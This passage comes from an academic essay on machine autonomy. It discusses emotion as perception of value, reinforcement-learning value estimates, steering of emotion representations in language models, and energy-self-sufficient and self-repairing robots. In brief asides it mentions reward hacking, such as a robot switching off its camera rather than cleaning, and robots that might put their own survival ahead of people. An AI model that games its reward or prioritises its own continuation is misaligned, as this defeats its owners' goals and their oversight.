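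Prinz has the most mechanical account of how a feeling could detect a value. He thinks each emotion registers a distinctive pattern of changes in the body, such as a racing heart and tense muscles. Because danger reliably causes one of these patterns, registering the pattern is a way of detecting danger. He compares an emotion to a radar detector in a car. The detector's beep doesn't resemble police radar, but it represents police radar because radar reliably causes it and somebody set the device up for that purpose.

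### Reasons, organs and beeps

We ask people for reasons for their fears and call some fears irrational, but nobody needs a reason to see a tomato as red. Many philosophers think this shows that fear isn't a perception. Seager suggests that we hold emotions to a higher standard because we think people have some control over them. Someone who badly wants to find her friend in a crowd may keep seeming to see her. Her wish has nothing to do with whether the friend is there, but she isn't being irrational, because she can't help what she seems to see. The philosopher Susanna Siegel answers differently, arguing that perceptions can be rational or irrational too.

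Seager concedes that emotion differs from sight, but a machine's way of registering value could differ from sight in the same respect. If a vacuum cleaner got stuck on one rug and then avoided every rug, we could criticise it for generalising from too little evidence, but it would still register rugs as something to avoid.

Another objection is that we have no sense organ for value. Eyes respond to light, but no part of the body responds to danger as such. Prinz can answer that the whole body is the organ, but values may not cause anything. The dog's teeth and speed make the heart race, and its dangerousness seems to add nothing to that effect. If we can perceive only what affects us, we never perceive danger. But a smoke alarm detects fires although it responds only to smoke, and a feeling could detect danger through its signs in the same way. Seager also compares value with colour. On some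 theories, objects don't really have the smooth, simple colours we see, though what we see still depends on their physical properties. He thinks our feelings likewise project value onto things, depending on how those things could help or harm us.

*The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value*, a 2024 paper in the journal *Philosophies*, raises a harder problem for the theory that emotions are perceptions of value. Fear seems naturally suited to presenting danger, whereas the radar detector's beep could just as well have represented the absence of police. The paper argues that the theory should be able to explain this difference, and that it can't.

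The paper argues that we can't explain why an emotion fits its object by what the emotion makes us do, for example by saying that fear suits danger because it makes us run away. It imagines emotionally inverted creatures, which feel disgust when they see something beautiful. If their disgust draws them towards beautiful things, they do everything we would do, but disgust still seems the wrong response to beauty. One could object that such creatures are impossible because the unpleasantness of disgust can't be separated from its tendency to drive us away. The paper replies that our pity for Anna Karenina can feel just like pity for a real person without moving us to help anyone.

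This example shows at most that a feeling can occur without its usual effect on action, but the case of the inverted creatures requires a feeling with the opposite effect. A reader of Tolstoy may also feel some urge to help and have no way to act on it. The paper presents as promising the idea that feelings are iconic, meaning that they represent value somewhat as a portrait represents a face.

For a machine, the link between signal and value clearly is arbitrary. Let $Q(a)$ be a program's estimate of how good an action $a$ would be. A programmer could store the opposite number, as a cost, and have the program choose the lowest:

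$\arg\max_a Q(a) = \arg\min_a \left[-Q(a)\right]$

The machine would behave exactly as before. A stored 7 therefore means "good" in one program and "bad" in the other, depending entirely on how the rest of the program uses it. If Prinz is right, that is enough to represent value. If his critic is right, the machine lacks whatever makes fear the natural way to be aware of danger. It would still register danger and act on it, which is all that premise 4 covers.

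### A description or a command?

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) uses valence, the goodness or badness that emotions, moods, pains and pleasures all share, to explain how feelings might register value. He distinguishes valence from the other parts of an emotion. When a hiker meets a grizzly bear, her brain appraises the bear as a threat, which makes her heart race and prepares her to run or freeze. The appraisal also makes the experience feel bad, and only this badness is valence.

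Carruthers argues that valence represents how good or bad something is for survival and reproduction. It does so by degree and without concepts, much as an animal can sense that one bush has more berries than another without being able to count. On the rival view, valence is a command about the experience it belongs to. Pleasure amounts to "more of this", and the hiker's fear includes "less of this".

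Carruthers's first piece of evidence comes from learning. A person about to eat an apple expects it to be pleasant to a certain degree. If it is better than expected, her brain raises the value it has stored for apples, and if it is worse, her brain lowers that value. Someone who is sick after eating a chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for weeks. Carruthers thinks the signals involved carry information about what is good or bad for the animal, and that this explains why they have come to guide its learning and choices. He thinks describing all this in terms of stored commands would add nothing.

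He also cites evidence about the brain. If valence were a command to do something, we would expect to find it near the areas that plan movements or maintain active goals, towards the top and sides of the frontal lobes. Neuroscientists instead find positive valence mainly in a network that connects the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, with the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes. Negative valence mainly involves the amygdala, the anterior insula and other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex.

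His last piece of evidence is that people often can't help looking at a gruesome accident. If their horror were a command to have less of the experience, we would expect them to look away. Their looking makes sense if horror represents the accident as very bad, because bad things are important to know about.

Kauppinen (2020), in *Relational Imperativism About Affective Valence*, treats feelings as a different kind of command. He thinks an antelope's fear of a lion chasing it is more like an order to run than a report that the lion is bad. The order concerns the world, not the experience, and it has authority because of something the antelope already cares about, such as staying alive. His main objection to views like Carruthers's is that representations only describe how things are, so they can't motivate anyone by themselves.

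The argument from attention doesn't work against Kauppinen, because people usually have to look at a danger to deal with it. The evidence about the brain is also less decisive than Carruthers suggests. It shows where a signal occurs, but whether the signal is a description or an order depends on how the rest of the brain uses it. The argument from learning is better, though it shows only that commands are unnecessary to explain learning. Carruthers's main evidence against Kauppinen is that feelings and urges can occur without each other. Animals sometimes work for things they don't enjoy, or make no effort to get a sugar solution they do enjoy. He concludes that an appraisal produces urges to act directly rather than through valence.

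Each of these theories leaves part of motivation to be explained. If valence is a representation, something else has to turn it into action. Carruthers says valence leads to action indirectly, by affecting decisions and drawing attention to things. If valence is a command, it moves the agent directly, but the "this" in "less of this" has to refer to something. If it refers to the experience, then a snail that learns to avoid a harmful food must in some sense refer to its own experiences. Carruthers accepts that a snail might do this without having any concept of experience. But if valence underlies all decisions, this reading would also imply that every decision aims at getting the agent certain experiences.

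A cleaning robot that aimed only at experiences would be vulnerable to the reward hacking that Kiefer described, and might switch off its camera instead of cleaning. A robot that cared about the floor itself, and whose signals represented the floor's state, would have no reason to do so.

### Knowing what to ignore

Before an agent can evaluate its options, it has to notice the facts that bear on them. Jaeger argued that algorithms can't solve this problem of relevance. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that animals solve it through emotions. We can't check whether every conclusion that follows from what we know matters. De Sousa thinks emotions spare us this by making a few features of a situation stand out and temporarily shutting out the rest, much as perception does.

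We aren't born afraid of red lights, but one on the instrument panel can instantly terrify a pilot. De Sousa attributes such reactions to what he calls paradigm scenarios, typical situations with typical responses that we learn first as small children and later from stories and culture. Seager says his theory also explains some of our stupidest mistakes. A worker was filling a petrol tanker with water to drive out the flammable vapour. It was too dark inside to see the water level, so he lit a cigarette lighter. He failed to make a very easy inference, presumably because he lacked the fear that would have drawn his attention to it.

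Seager's examples of machines that can't tell what is relevant include GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that answered "Queen Elizabeth" when asked who was president of the United States in 1600. Current language models rarely make that kind of mistake, and nobody had to give them fear to prevent it. They learned what tends to matter from enormous amounts of text. So emotion is probably only one solution to the problem of relevance. De Sousa could reply that the people who wrote the text already knew what mattered, partly through their emotions. This is probably true, but it concerns where the machine's sense of relevance came from, not whether the machine needs emotions of its own.

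### Which part of a machine registers value?

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has learned by reinforcement to avoid the stairs and to return to its dock before its battery runs out. It has several parts that one might compare to a feeling.

| Part | Example | Nearest counterpart in an animal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | No floor ahead | The sight of a cliff edge | Registers a fact about the world |
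| Internal-state monitor | Battery at 12% | Signals of low blood sugar | Registers a fact about the machine |
| Learned value estimate | "This position is worth −60" | Valence | Registers how good or bad the situation is |
| Reward | −100 after a fall | The pain of an injury | Corrects the value estimate |
| Action selection | Reverse | A decision | Turns estimates into movement |

A machine's learned value estimate is the best candidate for a perception of value. A sensor reading of "no floor ahead" is neither good nor bad by itself, and a battery level of 12% is bad only in relation to what the machine needs or aims at. The homeostatic reward of the previous section makes that comparison by measuring the battery's distance from a set point. The value estimate also accounts for things that haven't happened yet.

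Many programs learn such estimates from their own errors. Let $V(s)$ be the estimated value of situation $s$, $s'$ the situation that follows, $r$ the reward received on the way and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The error is

$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$

Suppose the machine is in the hall with a low battery and estimates the value of this situation at 4. Moving on gives it a reward of −1 and brings it within sight of the dock, a situation worth 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is $-1 + 9 - 4 = 4$, so the hall was better than estimated. If the machine corrects half of the error, its new estimate for the hall is 6. Carruthers describes the same kind of correction for apples.

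A value estimate also has the features that made fear look like perception. It is available immediately, without planning, and it can conflict with the machine's other information, roughly as the nervous passenger's fear conflicts with what the passenger knows. If the owner puts a gate across the stairs, the planning program may mark the area as safe on its map while the old estimate still reflects the earlier danger.

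A machine can be trained by reward without registering value. Pale moths became rarer on soot-blackened trees because birds could see them, but no moth had to register that dark wings were better. Similarly, a designer can use reward to adjust a program's behaviour and then remove the reward signal. The finished program keeps that behaviour, but no part of it has to evaluate its situation. Some learning methods never estimate value, and others do so only during training. A machine trained in these ways would have something like the direct urges that Carruthers describes, but no obvious counterpart to valence.

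Even a machine with a value estimate registers value only in a limited sense. By Carruthers's reasoning, a signal represents whatever explains why it has its role. An animal's valence has its role because it tracks what is good for the animal, whereas a program's estimate has its role because it predicted reward, so it represents future reward. Whether the machine values that reward depends on whose goal the reward expresses.

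Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, thinks any such mechanism is emotion in name only, because human emotions depend on hormones, brain structures and an evolutionary history that had as much to do with reproduction as with survival. He applies this criticism to Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks's robot Kismet, which showed artificial disgust by signalling that it rejected an unwanted stimulus. He thinks a robot could warn a running child that she might get hurt, but could not share her pleasure in running or weigh that pleasure against the risk as a parent does.

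He may be right that a machine without our biology would not have our emotions, but premise 4 doesn't require human feelings, and he allows that robots could have artificial affect with other goals and values. His examples give reason to doubt that robots could understand us from the inside, but not that they could value anything.

### A network that regulates itself

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 to give machines a counterpart to feeling by making them vulnerable. Damasio holds that feelings are the mental expression of the body's state, including how well it is staying within the limits needed for life. Man and Damasio therefore suggested building robots from soft materials with sensors throughout, so that the robots could register threats to their bodies and act to stay intact. They expected this to make the machines more adaptable. They also considered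 the danger that such robots would put themselves ahead of people, and suggested giving them further feelings so that they could understand the interests of others.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a simple version of the idea in software. They trained a small neural network, with hidden layers of 80 and 60 units, to recognise handwritten digits. The network's vulnerable "internal state" was its learning rate, which determines how much it changes after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower the rate, and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it.

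At regular intervals, such as every 100 digits, the network could "ingest" the current digit or reject it. To decide, it ran two simulations of itself on the digits it had recently seen, one with the changed learning rate and one with the present rate. It ingested the digit only if the change made the network more accurate. In the published example, the rate starts at 0.005 and changes by 0.0005 at a time.

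The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that, for example, every 0 was called a 9 and every 9 a 0. They compared the self-regulating network with one whose learning rate never changed and one whose rate wandered at random, and ran each test 20 times. When no labels changed, the fixed rate worked best. The self-regulating network was only slightly worse at up to about 10 swaps in each pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one for every 100 digits, the network with the fixed rate did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving. The results were similar with pictures of clothing.

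When the researchers alternated calm and stormy periods, the self-regulating network quickly raised its learning rate at the start of a storm. It was much slower to lower the rate after the storm ended, which may have made it less accurate in calm periods.

This shows that a network can benefit from regulating how fast it learns, but it is weaker evidence that being vulnerable helps. Man and colleagues describe a network that harms itself if it misreads a digit, much as a person might by mistaking beer for coffee. But in the algorithm they published, ingesting a digit has the effect that the network *predicted*, whatever the digit was. If the network misreads a 3 as an 8, its learning rate goes up, as it would for an 8. The network therefore chooses between a proposed change and no change, and the digits themselves can do it little harm.

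The comparison network also kept its initial learning rate of 0.005, so some of the advantage may have come from a higher rate. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with standard ways of adjusting the learning rate. A bad choice can make their network learn badly but can't destroy it. The network has a rudimentary way to evaluate its own condition, since it assesses how each change would affect its performance. But its performance matters to it only because the researchers made accuracy the test.

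### Emotion concepts inside language models

Nobody designed language models to have emotions, but researchers have found something related inside them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, and found internal representations of emotion concepts. Researchers usually describe such a representation as a direction in the model's internal activity. If $h$ is a list of numbers recording that activity and $v$ is the direction for an emotion such as joy, they can measure how strongly $h$ points along $v$. They can also "steer" the model by adding some amount $\alpha$ of the emotion while it is running:

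$h' = h + \alpha v$

If the model's output changes, the representation was affecting what the model does and not merely accompanying it.

According to Anthropic's summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the model's representations of emotions become active when it reads about characters who have those emotions, and also when a user describes an increasingly dangerous situation. When a user said that everything was terrible, the representation of "loving" became active before and during the model's sympathetic reply. Representations of pleasant emotions were stronger for the options the model preferred, and steering the model with them changed its preferences.

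Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, also steered models by changing emotion in their internal activity. This affected the models' reasoning, writing, safety and behaviour in multi-step tasks. Some emotions improved both performance and safety. Strengthening an emotion didn't always increase its effects, and could reverse them. Sun and colleagues compare this with findings in human psychology.

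These representations therefore affect behaviour, as premise 4 requires, but it is less clear that they register value for the model. A model that predicts text needs to represent fear to continue a story about a frightened character, and strengthening that representation will change what the character does. Anthropic points out that training also pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits. The model's own replies could depend on these representations in the same way a character's lines do.

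*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. It distinguishes the representation of an emotion concept from an emotion that belongs to the agent, and both from conscious feeling. An internal state would be evidence of the agent's own emotion if it tracked what had happened to the system itself and the system's knowledge of human emotions didn't fully explain it. One could compare a model whose own code has failed ten times with a model reading about somebody else's ten failures. A representation that responded equally to both would probably be a concept of frustration. One that responded mainly to the model's own failures and made the model change its approach would be a better candidate for a counterpart to frustration itself.

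The preference results come closest to meeting this standard because they concern what the model chooses, not just what it describes. They also suggest that a model may be able to evaluate options even though it no longer receives the reward used in training. It could have learned to do so from people's descriptions of what they liked and feared, so a machine might register value without ever having had a reward signal of its own.

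### Acting without feeling

The psychologist Amitai Shenhav makes the strongest claim in favour of premise 4. In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, he argues that, habits aside, affect is the only form of value that drives motivated action. Most theories of decision-making include a "cold" calculation of value that can compete with feelings, but Shenhav thinks this calculation is unnecessary. For example, someone writing a grant application can imagine winning the grant, missing the deadline or reading a new email. Each possibility has a feeling attached, and the feeling counts for more when the possibility seems more vivid and likely. She acts to move towards the better feelings and away from the worse ones.

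This also gives Shenhav an explanation of where goals come from. Models of self-control can explain how someone keeps writing the application, but they usually treat that goal as given. On his account, she doesn't need a separate goal, because she keeps writing as long as stopping feels worse and goes to lunch when her hunger becomes more pressing.

Shenhav presents this as a hypothesis, and his broad definition of affect makes it difficult to test. Affect includes very faint, brief and even neutral feelings, so it would be hard to find an action that no feeling could explain. If an animal works for something it doesn't enjoy, for example, he could say, perhaps rightly, that it is trying to relieve a craving. The hypothesis is also about creatures like us, so even if feelings drive everything that people do on purpose, some other kind of agent could rely on calculation alone.

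In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, the neuroscientist Gaurav Suri doubts that conscious feelings drive even our own actions. He gives the example of *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons. When it is hungry, it becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food, just as a hungry person becomes more willing to go out in the cold. The worm may have some faint experience, but probably nothing like our feeling of being motivated. Suri suggests that in people, too, one brain process produces both the action and the feeling, and the feeling only seems to be the cause. If so, a machine could be motivated without feeling anything.

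The worm shows that need can change behaviour without a rich conscious feeling. Human feelings could still have effects, since evolution could have given feelings a role in larger brains that they don't have in a worm. Premise 4 doesn't require consciousness, and Carruthers argues that valence can be unconscious because it sometimes helps determine which thoughts become conscious. The worm is therefore compatible with premise 4 as long as something in it registers its need for food.

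In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) describes Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She has no affect, so she never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. But she reflects on what to do, judges accurately what is worth doing, and responds appropriately to those judgements. She also knows enough about the world and hasn't been manipulated into her values. Mogensen thinks these conditions are sufficient for autonomy and that none of them requires feelings.

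One objection is that judgements can't move Artemis without some desire. Mogensen replies that a desire doesn't have to be a feeling. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man turns on every radio he finds, though he doesn't enjoy it and sees nothing good in it. The man has a desire in the sense that he is disposed to turn radios on, but this disposition doesn't make sense of what he does. A feeling of attraction could make sense of it, but Mogensen thinks a belief that turning on radios would do some good could as well. He also argues that a single mental state could be both such a belief and a desire.

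Engineers can make a machine's evaluations lead to action by connecting them to the procedure that selects actions. The radio man shows why this connection isn't enough for self-government. A vacuum cleaner that turns towards whatever it scores highest is more like him than like Artemis, because it doesn't judge that a clean floor is worth having and couldn't reconsider whether it is.

Artemis is a counterexample to premise 4 if "something that registers value" has to be a feeling, but she satisfies the premise if an evaluative judgement that guides action also counts. Such a judgement can count, because the premise requires only something that does what feelings do in animals. Kiefer would presumably object that no judgement could motivate her if she ran on digital hardware, but this objection is about what she is made of and would apply equally to artificial feelings.

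Mogensen also uses Artemis to separate autonomy from welfare. Most theories of welfare imply that something can be good for you only if you can respond to it with feeling. Artemis has no feelings about anything, so on these theories nothing is good or bad for her. Some philosophers disagree, holding that knowledge, for instance, is good for anyone who has it. Mogensen argues that even if nothing is good or bad for her, we would owe her respect as a self-governing agent, and that it would be wrong to kill many beings like her just to give a hamster a treat.

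If he is right, the enactivists were wrong to require that things can go well or badly for an autonomous agent. Artemis could devote herself to getting a vaccine to a remote village because she judges that the people there matter, even if neither success nor failure would make her own life better or worse. She would still need power and working parts to deliver the vaccine, which would be reason enough to look after herself.

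## Can robots keep themselves powered and repaired?

Under premise 5, a system that others must keep running is autonomous only as long as they do so. An agent like Artemis could last a long time without help if she could find her own power and repair her own parts. Engineers have built robots that look for electricity, run on dead flies, or replace a failed limb, but people still do some of the work of keeping these robots running.

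### Work, find fuel, refuel

*Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (McFarland and Spier, 1997) treats the life of a self-sufficient robot as a repeating cycle of work, finding fuel and refuelling. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a 50 Wh battery that draws 25 W while working and charges at a net 50 W on its dock would work for two hours on a full battery, then need one hour to recharge.

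Travelling to and from the dock also uses energy. If the trip takes six minutes each way at 25 W, the two trips use 5 Wh and leave 45 Wh for cleaning. The machine then cleans for 1.8 hours in every three-hour cycle, or 60% of the time instead of 67%.

A robot has to meet two conditions to stay within its limits. Over a whole cycle, it must take in at least as much energy as it spends:

$P_c t_c \ge P_w t_w + P_f t_f$

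Here $P$ is power, $t$ is time, and the subscripts stand for charging, working and travelling to and from the charger. The robot must also have enough energy left at every moment to reach the charger. It can meet the first condition on average for months and still end up in a distant room with too little energy to get back. In *Energetically autonomous robots*, Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006) describe McFarland and Spier's requirement as avoiding an "irrecoverable debt in any vital resource". A robot vacuum cleaner with a flat battery three metres from its dock has such a debt, even though the dock could supply all the electricity it needs.

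A robot with several needs also has to choose which to meet first. *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour* (Wawerla and Vaughan, 2008) reports that McFarland and Spier found a simple rule that can manage two resources. The rule combines how much the robot lacks of each resource with how strong the signs are that the resource is available. Suppose a mopping robot multiplies the two. If it is 60% short of charge and the signal from its dock is faint, at 0.2, charging scores 12. If it is also 30% short of water and close to the tap, with a signal of 0.8, water scores 24, so it refills its tank first. Wawerla and Vaughan object that a robot following this rule doesn't look ahead or allow for what it loses by switching activities.

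Wawerla and Vaughan's own model concerns work that loses value the longer it waits. They show that a robot doing such work should either leave with just enough energy to reach the charger or never leave. If it stays, it spends the energy for the trip on a little more work and then stops for good. With the figures above, staying gives the vacuum cleaner six extra minutes of work. If the work loses half its value every hour, those minutes are worth about 5.8 minutes of work done immediately. All the work the robot could do after recharging is worth about 31 minutes, so it should go back. If the work loses 90% of its value every hour, as it might in a rescue, the extra minutes are worth about 5.4 minutes and all the work after recharging only about 1.6, so the robot should stay. Its owner would presumably agree, since owners, as Wawerla and Vaughan point out, care about the work and not about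 how long the robot lasts.

### Who maintains the charger?

Comparing going back with staying assumes that the robot and its charger will last forever. At eight cycles a day, a battery that can take 500 full charges would wear out in about nine weeks. Once the battery's capacity had fallen to 25 Wh, the robot could still do useful work near its dock, but not in a room half an hour away, because travelling there and back would use the whole charge. The dock's contacts also get dirty, and the dock depends on a power grid that people run.

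Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, describes the conditions an autonomous machine would have to monitor. The survival conditions cover energy, memory, computation, communication, physical integrity, and tolerable temperature and pressure. Other conditions concern faults and intrusions, keeping skills up to date, and keeping the trust of other agents. When a condition fails, the machine finds goals that could restore it. If its battery is low, for example, it could recharge at station A, recharge at station B or replace the battery. It rules out any goals that are impossible or forbidden and chooses the most useful of the rest.

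Each option depends on something that already exists, such as a working station or a spare battery. Sifakis accepts this, saying that an agent needs maintenance and sometimes the cooperation of others. He also treats the survival conditions as prerequisites for a mission, such as carrying passengers, so his agent looks after itself so that it can do its job, as Omohundro predicted.

A robot with solar panels can run without grid power, but it may need to move to collect enough sunlight. Melhuish and colleagues cite NASA's solar-powered Mars rover Spirit as a robot that had shown it could sustain itself. In 2009, however, Spirit got stuck in soft soil, where it couldn't tilt its panels towards the low winter sun to collect enough light, and NASA lost contact with it the following year.

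### Competing for a charging station

In the 1990s, researchers in Brussels gave robots an energy supply that they had to defend. Constructor University's *Robot Ecosystem* credits the idea to Luc Steels and David McFarland. In *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents*, Steels defines an autonomous agent as a physical system with its own resources for operating independently, including energy, computing power and body parts. He says its primary goal is to sustain itself.

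The robots were small Lego vehicles with rechargeable batteries. They charged by driving between two disks, which touched rods at the top and bottom of the robot. A blue light marked the charging station. Boxes elsewhere in the arena held yellow lamps that drew current from the same supply, and when all the lamps were fully lit, they left too little for charging. A robot could free up current by repeatedly bumping into a box to dim its lamp, but the lamp slowly brightened again.

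Steels didn't program the robots to park or to attack lamps. Several simple behaviours ran at the same time, and their effects on the motors added up. One behaviour turned the robot towards blue light:

turn = constant × (difference in blue light between the two sides) × (energy deficit)

The emptier the battery, the more strongly the light attracted the robot. If the robot hit the side of the station, its obstacle avoidance made it back away, and the light drew it in again until it was between the disks. As the battery filled, it drew less current, which weakened the signal keeping the robot still, and the robot drove off. In the same way, attraction to yellow light and obstacle avoidance together made the robot ram a box until the lamp went dim.

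With two robots, one could charge while the other dimmed the lamps. Steels intended that neither could survive alone, so each would benefit from letting the other charge. But he reports that the finished system worked with one robot as well as with two. People who didn't know the design thought the robots were cooperating, but their survival doesn't seem to have depended on it. A later version added a camera that could see well but couldn't move to the charging station, so it had to cooperate with the mobile robots.

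When Steels wrote, a sturdier version that could run for days was still under construction. His robots did more to secure their energy than a robot vacuum cleaner does, because they protected their supply as well as finding it. But people provided the electricity, and the robots could not fix a worn motor or a broken charging rod.

### Running on flies

Melhuish and colleagues at the University of the West of England in Bristol built a robot, EcoBot-II, that ran on microbial fuel cells instead of mains electricity. In these cells, bacteria break down food and release electrons. The electrons pass through the robot's circuits to an electrode exposed to the air, where they combine with oxygen and hydrogen ions to form water. The bacteria came from a sewage works, and the researchers fed one dead fly to each of the robot's eight cells.

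Each cell supplied about 20 millionths of a watt on average, far too little to run a motor continuously. The robot therefore stored the energy until it had enough for a short burst. It rolled about 2 cm towards a light, measured the temperature, sent the reading by radio and stood still again.

Melhuish and colleagues say this happened about every 14 minutes for 12 days, but their table of results lists only 150 moves in 264 hours for the long runs, or about one every 106 minutes. The robot covered about 2 metres in that time. The eight flies contained about 701 joules of chemical energy, of which the robot used 9.5, or 1.35%. At 25 W, the vacuum cleaner would use that much in less than half a second.

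The robot couldn't catch flies or get rid of its waste. People fed it, moistened its electrodes with artificial seawater every day, typically for the first five days, and topped up the cells with rainwater. In an earlier project, Slugbot, the same group tried unsuccessfully to power a robot from food, according to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*.

*EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) describes a successor designed to collect food and water, digest the food and expel the waste. The robot had 48 fuel cells in two tiers. It emptied its gut every 24 hours and extracted about 1% of the energy in its food, according to Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010). According to Scientific American, removing the waste kept the bacteria from poisoning themselves. EcoBot-III ran for seven days on sludge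 before a mechanical failure required human intervention.

The bacteria in these robots metabolise in Boden's strongest sense and multiply, but they don't maintain the motors, pumps or frame. An EcoBot is therefore not constitutively autonomous, although the bacteria inside it are.

### Picking up new limbs

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) addressed repair in *Robot Metabolism*. They use "robot metabolism" for growth in which a robot gets no active physical help, except from robots made of the same components, and takes in only energy, robots and robot parts.

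Their building block, the Truss Link, is a battery-powered bar that extends from 28 to 43 cm and has a magnetic connector at each end. By itself, it can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat shape with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge and folded against an obstacle to make a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move about two-thirds faster down a gentle slope.

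The robot could also replace a part. A Truss Link whose battery runs low contracts and lets go of its neighbours. In a demonstration lasting about six minutes, a tetrahedron attached itself to a spare link and dropped its "dead" walking stick. It then toppled twice to get into position and picked up the spare.

In all the physical experiments, a person controlled the links from a keyboard, sometimes by starting preprogrammed movements. The operator learned how to make a tetrahedron while the team adjusted the course over 37 attempts, and first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. With help from another robot, which lifted the links from a platform like a crane, the team made three tetrahedrons in ten attempts, after testing various arrangements over 61 trials.

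Wyder and colleagues also simulated links that received random commands. In 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, the flat shape with a tail appeared in 44.3% of runs, but no tetrahedron formed. They argue that links acting at random could still "grow" given more time, since an operator had shown that a tetrahedron was possible. But we can't infer from the operator's success how long random links would take. With no tetrahedron in 2,000 runs, the chance of one forming in a given run could be as high as about $3/2{,}000$, or 0.15%, but it could also be one in a billion.

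These robots took in finished parts. Each link came with motors, magnets and a charged battery, and its materials cost more than $200. Wyder and colleagues say a custom-built version could include a charging circuit, so a dead link in the current version presumably remains useless until somebody recharges it. Unlike a cell, these robots could repair themselves only as long as people kept making their parts.

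### How much of itself could a machine make?

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could make a complete copy of itself. His design has a constructor, which builds anything from a coded description, a copier, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller, which operates both. Suppose they have a description $D$ of all three:

1. The constructor follows $D$ and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
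2. The copier duplicates $D$.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and starts it.

Von Neumann used the description $D$ twice, first as instructions to follow and then as an object to copy. $D$ therefore did not need a description of itself, which would have needed another description, and so on without end. Biologists later found that cells also use DNA both as instructions and as an object to copy.

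Von Neumann's machine built copies of itself from ready-made parts, so his argument shows that self-copying is logically possible but does not explain where the parts would come from. *Material closure* is the share of its own parts that a system can make. It differs from the organisational closure of living things, which concerns how a system's processes depend on one another.

In 1980 a NASA study considered a factory on the Moon that would start with a 100-ton "seed", grow and eventually copy itself. The factory would have to get most of its material from the lunar soil, because the purpose of self-copying is to avoid launching everything from Earth. Freitas, who took part in the study, presents one possible design, which nobody has built, and discusses its material closure (how far it could supply its own materials).

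Even a very high degree of closure leaves a lot to import. If a factory has 10,000 parts and can make 99% of them, somebody else has to supply

$10{,}000 \times (1 - 0.99) = 100$

parts for every copy. To grow from one factory to 1,024, it would need 102,300 imported parts. It would need far fewer just to keep itself in repair. If each part lasted ten years on average, about 1,000 would fail each year, of which 10 would have to come from outside. A store of 100 suitable spares would then last about ten years.

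The last 1% is difficult because the equipment for making those parts also has parts. Suppose the factory adds a workshop that can produce the missing 100, but the workshop has 5,000 parts of its own and the enlarged factory can make only 90% of those 5,000. The factory now has 15,000 parts and needs 500 from outside, so its closure falls from 99% to about 97%.

Computer chips are the clearest example of this problem. They require extremely pure silicon and patterns with details much smaller than a bacterium. The machines that make them are among the most complicated that people build, and contain many chips themselves. Motors are easier, because a crude one needs little more than iron, copper wire and insulation. But a compact, strong motor also needs good magnets and precise bearings, which come from different materials and processes. Wyder and colleagues say that the available linear actuators,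 the motors that extend and shorten a Truss Link, limited its length, weight and strength.

A factory could reduce its imports by using simpler parts, such as slow, bulky electronics. It could also store chips. Because chips are light, a factory that imported all of them might still make more than 99% of its own mass. Its self-sufficiency score can therefore vary greatly depending on whether one counts parts or weighs them. Neither measure shows how long the factory could last without deliveries, since a single missing chip can stop a machine weighing many tons.

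Living things can't make everything they need either. The human body can't make vitamin C or nine of the amino acids in its proteins. But these nutrients, like oxygen, have too many sources for anyone to cut off, whereas the parts a robot can't make come from a few specialised factories.

### What each machine secures for itself

| Machine | Energy | Parts | Repair | Making replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
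| Robot vacuum cleaner | Finds its dock | None | None | None |
| Steels's robots | Find the station and dim the lamps that drain it | None | None | None |
| EcoBot-II | Digests flies that people supply | None | None, though its bacteria maintain themselves | Only new bacteria |
| EcoBot-III | Takes in and digests food and expels the waste | None | None, though its bacteria maintain themselves | Only new bacteria |
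| Truss Link robots | Use the charge in the links they pick up | Pick up finished links, with an operator | Replace a dead link, with an operator | None |
| Lunar factory (design only) | Would use sunlight | Would process lunar soil | Would replace its own worn parts | Would make most of its parts |
| Bacterium | Takes in food or light | Makes them from nutrients | Continuous | Makes nearly everything and copies itself |

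A machine can manage without people only until it fails to meet one of its needs, however well it meets the others. Spirit could collect its own energy until it got stuck, and EcoBot-III could process its food until a mechanism broke.

The table also shows that self-maintenance is a poor measure of self-direction. The Truss Link robots went furthest in replacing their own parts, but a person decided almost everything they did. The vacuum cleaner can't even replace a brush, but it chooses its route and decides when to recharge. Premise 5 is plausible as a claim about how long a machine can keep acting autonomously, but being better able to repair itself doesn't necessarily make a machine more self-governing while it is running.

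## Can software agents pay for their own existence?

A software agent doesn't have to make spare parts if it can pay people to run and repair the computers it uses. It might sell translations or code from a rented server and spend the income on processor time. Premise 5 would still apply to an agent that paid its way, because people would have to keep it running. But the payment would give them a reason to do so even if they didn't care about the agent.

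### The break-even condition

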